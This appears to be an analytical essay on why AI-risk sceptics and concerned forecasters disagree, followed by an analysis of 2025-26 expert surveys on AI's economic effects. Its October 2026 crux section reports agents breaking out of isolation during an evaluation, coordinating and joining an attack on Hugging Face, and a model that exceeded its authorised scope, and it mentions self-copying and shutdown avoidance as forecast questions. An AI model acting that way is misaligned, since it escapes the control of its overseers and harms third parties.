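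A hypothetical pair of participants shows why the figure is so small. The concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and gives this finding a 25% chance. Their forecast would rise to 31% if the finding occurred and fall to 23% if it didn't. The sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and gives the finding a 1% chance. Their forecast would rise to 1% if it occurred and fall to about 0.09% if it didn't. The gap between them is now 24.9 points. It would widen to 30 points if the finding occurred, even though the sceptic's forecast would have risen tenfold, and narrow to 22.9 if it didn't. The expected gap is 24.7 points using the concerned participant's probabilities and 23.0 using the sceptic's.

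Neither of them can expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have moved it, though each can expect the other to be surprised. The sceptic's low starting point also limits how likely they can think a large increase is. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%.

Two people can disagree greatly even when a question exists that would settle most of their disagreement, although the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggests that if such a question existed, they would already disagree less. In an example from the full report, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%. By 2030 they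 will know whether the growth happened, and will agree almost completely about extinction.

The search could therefore have found a much better crux, and its failure to find one is evidence about these 22 people. They did disagree about 2030. For example, the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the United States would require testing of AI systems before release, and the median sceptic gave 10%. But neither would have changed their estimate of the risk much after learning the answer. The same was true of whether AI would write successful apps and academic review articles, and whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year.

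### Agreement about the more distant future

The groups agreed much more about what AI would eventually be able to do. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Some sceptics said that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm.

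They also gave similar probabilities that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period.

If a 30% risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points of it would fall before 2100, far more than the sceptics' 0.12%. The two estimates are compatible because the 30% includes outcomes less severe than extinction and the sceptics expected AI to become dominant much later. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

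I put less weight on the thousand-year agreement than on the agreement about 2100, because people have even less basis for forecasting the year 3000, and 30% may just mean "quite possibly". But the thousand-year agreement shows that "sceptic" is a misleading label for some of these people. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

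### Why so few people changed their minds

Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on a single subject, with moderators and regular calls, which addresses many of the complaints about the 2022 tournament. More time together or meetings in person might still have helped.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement either. When participants listed the other side's best arguments, their lists mostly matched the ones that side gave. The concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics distrust theories without real-life examples and think it is very hard to kill everyone. But the researchers judged the match themselves. They never directly asked participants whether the other side had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't.

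The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned group's list included the reply that many things would have to go right for it to survive, but a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that this argument was missing from the sceptics' summaries. Suppose five independent things matter, each with an even chance of going right. The risk of catastrophe is 3% if all five must go wrong to cause it, but 97% if all five must go right to prevent it. People can agree about every step and still reach opposite conclusions because they treat different outcomes as the default.

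The two groups did start from different defaults. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Another commenter asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects or only on AI. The study didn't test this.

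Loyalty to peers may also have played a part. Each group's most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would rise to 1% if the tournament's superforecasters reached a median of 5%, but wouldn't move if leading alignment researchers halved their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people expect peers whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only after learning something important. That is sensible, but if everyone waits for their own side to move first, talking to the other side won't achieve much.

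### Weak arguments or stubborn people?

Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) argues that people were right not to change their views much, because the arguments are weak evidence. Its writer, who doubts that AI will cause explosive growth, cites a 2026 economic model by Jones and Tonetti. Under some assumptions, growth passes 20% a year and keeps accelerating, and under others it continues as usual. Someone who doesn't know which assumptions are right learns little from the model about what to expect, so they fall back on their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI.

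The arithmetic supports this. To go from 0.1% to 20%, a sceptic has to multiply the odds by 250. An argument that multiplies them by 1.5 raises the forecast only to 0.15%, and reaching 20% would take about 14 independent arguments of that strength. The essay acknowledges that calling an argument weak because it failed to persuade anyone risks being circular. The growth model example avoids this by showing why the argument should have little force.

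But weak arguments from the concerned group don't fully justify the sceptics' very low forecasts, because the concerned group's forecasts are evidence too. A sceptic who saw even a 1% chance that the concerned group was right to say 25% would have to put the risk at 0.25% or more. The median sceptic ended at 0.12%, which is a lot of confidence on a question where nobody has a track record. It leaves almost no room for the possibility that eleven informed people had understood something the sceptics hadn't.

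Others suspect motivated reasoning, a possibility Karger and colleagues raised about the 2022 tournament. A commenter on the institute's post applied it mainly to the concerned group, arguing that people who work on AI safety are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising their risk estimate to 2% or 3%. The commenter also thought that if an argument failed to persuade people with good forecasting records, that was a strong sign it wasn't good enough. Sceptics can have motives too, since a forecaster known for calm judgment may not want to be taken in by a dramatic story. The study offers no way to measure either motive.

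The choice of participants is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. The organisers wanted people who disagreed strongly, and they drew the sceptics from a tournament in which experts had already spent months trying to persuade them. They chose the concerned participants partly for their ability to argue the case for concern. People with less settled views might have moved much further, so the study can't show how a typical panel would respond to eight weeks of discussion.

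Small changes are also common when scholars work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey in which about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had new experimental results to consider, while the participants here had mostly arguments.

The cruxes will provide a better test when they resolve, because participants wrote down in advance how they would respond. If METR announces the finding and a sceptic who said they would move to 1% stays at 0.1%, motivated reasoning will look more likely. If the sceptic does move to 1%, that will support the view that the arguments in 2023 were too weak.

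### The cruxes in October 2026

The METR question has become less hypothetical. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) describes an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The sceptics had said this kind of real-world demonstration would matter to them. But the incident doesn't by itself establish that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, so it isn't enough to answer the question with a yes.

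Another of the sceptics' top questions was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it showed power-seeking behaviour. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) described a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. This isn't a clear example, because shelving a release is different from disabling a system, and a model can exceed its scope without seeking power. One participant had complained in 2023 that a similar question was almost meaningless because the answer depended so heavily on who was judging.

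Both groups said they would worry less if global corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level. Spending has instead risen, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to increase their capital spending by 77% in 2026, to $725 billion, much of it for AI (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*). The sceptics were also interested in whether the United States and China would join an intergovernmental organisation for AI safety with a budget of more than $20 million. So far, the two countries have agreed only to a dialogue (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

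Progress has been much faster in mathematics, which hardly counted as a crux. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, October 2026), though some of the results may contain errors. In 2023 the median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would meet the study's test for solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 10%. For the median sceptic, knowing the answer had no value for estimating the risk of catastrophe. AI can therefore exceed both groups' expectations in mathematics without bringing their estimates of the danger closer together.

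## Economists and AI specialists answering separately: the 2025–26 forecasts of AI's economic effects

People in the 2022 and 2023 studies spent weeks or months reading each other's arguments. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) instead collected forecasts without any discussion. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 who worked at AI companies and 25 who studied AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public completed an online survey. It took eight hours on average. When a respondent's forecasts contradicted each other, the researchers wrote back so that the respondent could correct them.

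Respondents read descriptions of three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. With rapid progress, no freelance programmer can outperform it, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. The descriptions concern what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

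Respondents gave a probability for each scenario. They then forecast the American economy unconditionally, allowing for everything they thought might happen, and again assuming each scenario in turn had come true. The table gives average probabilities and median forecasts. Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
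|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Yearly growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
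| Participation in 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| Participation in 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The economists thought moderate or rapid AI progress more likely than not, yet expected the economy to grow only slightly faster than the 2.4% a year of the previous five years. The reason they gave most often was that new technologies spread slowly. Their forecast for 2025–29 was still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that the researchers compared it with. Every group's median growth forecast under rapid progress was far below the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

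If AI progresses rapidly, the economists' median forecast is that labor force participation will fall from 62% in early 2026 to 55% in 2050. If AI progresses slowly, they expect it to fall to 59.2%, and Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. That difference is about 11 million of today's adults, which they round to 10 million jobs.

This figure depends on how the researchers adjusted the sample. Only about 3% of the experts they invited finished the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers therefore gave more weight to experienced economists and North Americans, so that one person's answers could count 13 times as much as another's. This adjustment lowered the economists' median for 2050 under rapid progress from 58% to 55%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of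 AI*, a summary of the study, calls the 69 "leading economists", but only two of them came from the researchers' category for well-known economists.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about what that would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues split up the variance in their respondents' forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion.

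For several questions, people gave low, middle and high forecasts, both unconditionally and assuming rapid progress. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts and calculated what they implied for slow or moderate progress, combined into one scenario. They then pooled everyone's distributions and divided the total variance into four parts. These are the results for the economists.

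| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the economy, given the pace of AI | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given the pace of AI | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the pace of AI | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

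Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all gave identical forecasts. The rest comes from disagreement, nearly all of it about how a given pace of AI progress would affect the economy.

The contribution of disagreement about pace is so small because of how it arises:

variance from disagreement about pace = (difference in average growth between the scenarios)² × variance of the probabilities people give to rapid progress

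The published shares imply that the economists expected growth in 2025–29 to be about one percentage point higher if progress was rapid. Their estimates of the chance of rapid progress ranged from 7% at the lower quartile to 20% at the upper. That 13-point difference changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. But their growth forecasts assuming rapid progress differed by 1.6 points, from 2.9% at the lower quartile to 4.5% at the upper.

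The finding therefore depends on the economists' belief that even very capable AI would add only modestly to growth. Karger and colleagues give an invented example with the opposite result. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. In this example, disagreement about pace accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects for 3%. Cunningham could still be right about a debate that includes more people who expect explosive growth.

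Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario also hides some disagreement about pace. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.0% if progress is slow and 2.6% if it is moderate, but one thinks slow progress is much more likely than the other does. The method counts the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about the economy. Based on the economists' actual answers, this misclassified disagreement probably makes up only about 1% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2025–29, so it doesn't overturn the result.

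The results for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two people can agree that progress will be rapid until then and still expect very different AI in 2050, if one of them thinks progress will stall in 2031. The method treats any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about the economy. The researchers also acknowledge that people may have pictured different AI abilities for the same scenario. They think this had little effect, because most people who departed from the descriptions made the same changes, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

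### Do the disciplines form a hidden profile?

A meeting between AI specialists and economists could solve the problem in the way that pooling facts solves a hidden profile, but only if each field knows facts that the other doesn't and those facts change the answer when combined. AI specialists may know more about what the machines can do, for example, and economists more about how economies respond. People must also be able to recognise the value of facts from outside their own field, or hearing them will make no difference.

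Respondents' written reasons are the best evidence of what each group knew. The table sorts some of these reasons into facts (which others could check), models (claims about how one thing leads to another), and starting beliefs (which people hold before considering the details of AI).

| Reason | Who gave it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| National accounts don't count retraining and new business processes as assets, so productivity can look low while firms adopt AI | An economist | Fact, with a model attached |
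| Power plants and data centres take years to build | Economists | Fact |
| AI will take decades to raise productivity, as electrification did | Economists | Model |
| AI may disappoint investors, and firms will then struggle to raise money | AI policy researchers, more than other groups | Model |
| Further progress in AI will bring diminishing returns | AI company staff and superforecasters, more than other groups | Model |
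| Growth will probably stay close to its past rate | Superforecasters, as their main reason | Starting belief |
| A rich country can't sustain growth of 10% a year | Economists | Starting belief |

In laboratory experiments, someone who hears that a candidate has another good point can add it to the list. Economists and AI specialists can share facts in this way, but they still have to judge what those facts imply. An engineer who hears that electrification took decades to raise productivity has to decide whether AI will spread in the same way. The economist has probably thought about the history more carefully, but the engineer may know a reason why software that can help install itself would spread faster.

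The accounting rule is a good candidate for an unshared fact, because many computer scientists have probably never heard of it. Learning about it could lower their forecasts of measured productivity over the next few years. Several economists made a related point about data centres. When firms invest heavily in equipment, statisticians credit much of the resulting gain to the equipment and less to total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses its workers and capital together.

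Staff at AI companies may know how an unreleased system performs, or how often customers give up on a product after a trial. Nothing of this kind appears in the study's summaries of their reasons, perhaps because their employers wouldn't let them share it. Policy researchers may know which regulations officials are drafting, but they stood out in the survey for their concern about an investment bubble.

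The survey had no separate group of security specialists. They might know about break-ins or failed tests that companies have kept quiet, which could lower a forecast of how quickly banks and hospitals will hand work over to AI. One economist did raise security concerns, writing that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it, and that a war or an engineered disease might then reduce growth to zero.

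The main reasons were broadly similar across the groups. Economists often mentioned shortages of chips and electricity, even though these are engineering problems. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems that the forecasters all had the same facts, because the researchers used a language model to identify the most common themes. A fact that only one person knows can't be a common theme, and it also has fewer chances to come up in a meeting. To find such facts, researchers would have to look for reasons that appear only once and ask whether they are true and important.

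Nobody can yet tell whether pooling the two fields' facts would change the forecasts. In a hidden profile, each person's own facts favour the wrong answer. Here, AI specialists' knowledge of impressive results from an unreleased system would raise growth forecasts, while economists' evidence of slow adoption would lower them. If each field leans a little towards its own evidence, the average of their separate forecasts may already be about right, and pooling the facts would improve it little.

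Outsiders can also check economists' claims more easily than AI specialists' claims. For example, anyone can look up an accounting rule, but an economist can't verify a claim about a secret test. Models are even harder to pass on, since participants in the 2023 collaboration mostly understood each other's arguments and still disagreed.

The strongest evidence against a hidden profile is that economists disagree so much with each other, even though they have similar training and read many of the same papers. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement within groups was larger than the differences between groups. Facts that only one discipline knows can't explain disagreement within a discipline. Individual economists may still know different things, but then the remedy is to pool evidence among economists as well as across fields.

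Researchers could test this directly by giving a random half of the economists a page of facts from AI engineers, and a random half of the engineers a page from economists, then asking everyone for new forecasts. If the facts matter, forecasts should change more among the people who received them than among those who didn't, though researchers would need real outcomes to know whether the forecasts had moved in the right direction.

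### Combining one group's probabilities with another group's growth forecasts

An organiser doesn't need a meeting to use each group's knowledge of its own subject. If AI specialists know more about the pace of AI and economists know more about growth, the organiser can take the probabilities from one and the conditional forecasts from the other:

expected growth = P(slow) × growth if slow + P(moderate) × growth if moderate + P(rapid) × growth if rapid

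The AI specialists' average probabilities were 38.1%, 45.9% and 16.1%. For 2045–49, the economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0% if progress was slow, 2.8% if moderate and 3.5% if rapid. Combining them gives

0.381 × 2.0% + 0.459 × 2.8% + 0.161 × 3.5% = 2.6%

The average of the two groups' unconditional medians, 2.5% and 3.0%, is 2.75%. This average gives AI specialists and economists equal weight on how firms and workers will respond to AI, a question that may be outside the specialists' expertise. The combined forecast uses the specialists' answers only for the pace of AI progress.

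The next table shows all four ways of pairing the probabilities with the growth forecasts.

| | Economists' growth forecasts | AI specialists' growth forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Economists' probabilities** | 2.59% | 3.64% |
| **AI specialists' probabilities** | 2.61% | 3.68% |

Swapping the two groups' probabilities changes the result by at most 0.04 points, while swapping their growth forecasts changes it by more than one point. An organiser should therefore spend the panel's time on why the AI specialists expect 5.3% growth under rapid progress and the economists only 3.5%, and very little of it on whether the chance of rapid progress is 14% or 16%.

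The combined forecast is also easy to update. If everyone agrees in 2030 that progress has been rapid, the organiser can change the probabilities to 0%, 0% and 100%, which raises the forecast to 3.5%. No news about the three scenarios can raise it further, because 3.5% is the highest of the economists' conditional forecasts.

The method assumes that both groups mean the same thing by each scenario. If the AI specialists' "rapid progress" includes excellent robots and the economists' doesn't, the calculation multiplies the probability of one scenario by the growth expected in a different one. The method also assumes that the scenario captures everything the AI specialists know that matters for growth. If they also know that the new systems will be easy to install in ordinary offices, an economist who learned this might raise the 3.5% forecast, but the formula doesn't include that information.

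Using medians causes a further problem. The AI specialists' own probabilities and growth forecasts combine to 3.7%, but their median unconditional forecast was 3.0%. The medians of a group's answers don't have to add up in the way that one person's answers do, so this gap doesn't mean that individuals contradicted themselves. The organiser could avoid the problem by using means, but a few extreme answers would then matter more. The organiser could also pair each AI specialist with each economist, do the calculation for every pair, and report the range as well as the middle of the results.

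Finally, deciding whom to trust on which subject also requires judgment. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI results that happened, but those results were closely related. There is no comparable record of who best predicts growth in a world with highly capable AI, because such a world has not existed.

### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers every month. Repeated surveys can show how experts react to news, which a single survey can't. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and members of the public for comparison.

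In February 2026, LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the economic survey, and Karger and colleagues compared the two sets of results. The median LEAP economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey. LEAP recruited its economists differently, so they may have been more optimistic about AI from the start. They also answered later than many people in the main survey, which had opened in October, so some may have been reacting to new systems. Their forecast of growth in 2025–29 under rapid progress was similar, at 3.0% compared with 3.3% in the main survey.

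LEAP also surveyed 51 computer scientists, who weren't a separate group in the main survey. Their median chance of rapid progress was 15%, lower than the LEAP economists' 20%, but they expected rapid progress to have larger effects. If it happened, their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 50%, compared with the economists' 55%, and a quarter of them said 30% or less. Their median growth forecast for 2045–49 was 5.5%, compared with the economists' 4.0%. The computer scientists may understand better how many jobs AI could do in that scenario, or they may underestimate how readily people find new ones.

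AI specialists and superforecasters in LEAP also gave rapid progress a higher probability than their counterparts in the main survey. The median among AI specialists was 23% in LEAP and 15% in the main survey, and among superforecasters it was 15% and 10%. The public's median hardly differed. Karger and colleagues see this as early evidence that several groups have begun to expect faster progress.

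Even the higher figures may be too low. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI despite discussing their forecasts for months, so a panel can make this mistake with or without discussion.

Separate answers prevent herding within a survey, since nobody can copy a colleague's number or defer to a famous one. But they don't make people's errors independent. LEAP's members follow the same news, and everyone in the main survey saw a chart of past growth next to the box for their forecast. Karger and colleagues suggest that this chart may have pulled forecasts too close to past growth. The four groups' medians for growth in 2025–29 were all 2.4% or 2.5%. If growth turns out to be 4%, neither averaging those medians nor adding respondents with the same bias would have corrected the error.

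An organiser could measure the chart's influence by hiding it from a random half of the respondents. LEAP could also show its members how their earlier forecasts of AI capabilities turned out before asking for new ones. This might correct a shared tendency to expect too little progress.

Correcting the forecasts of AI progress wouldn't necessarily correct the forecasts of growth, though. An economist who became certain that progress would be rapid might still expect growth of only 3.5%, and benchmark scores can't show whether that is too low. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the groups' economic forecasts with what happens, starting with those for 2030. If progress by then has been slow or moderate, the results will provide little evidence about who was right about the economic effects of rapid progress.
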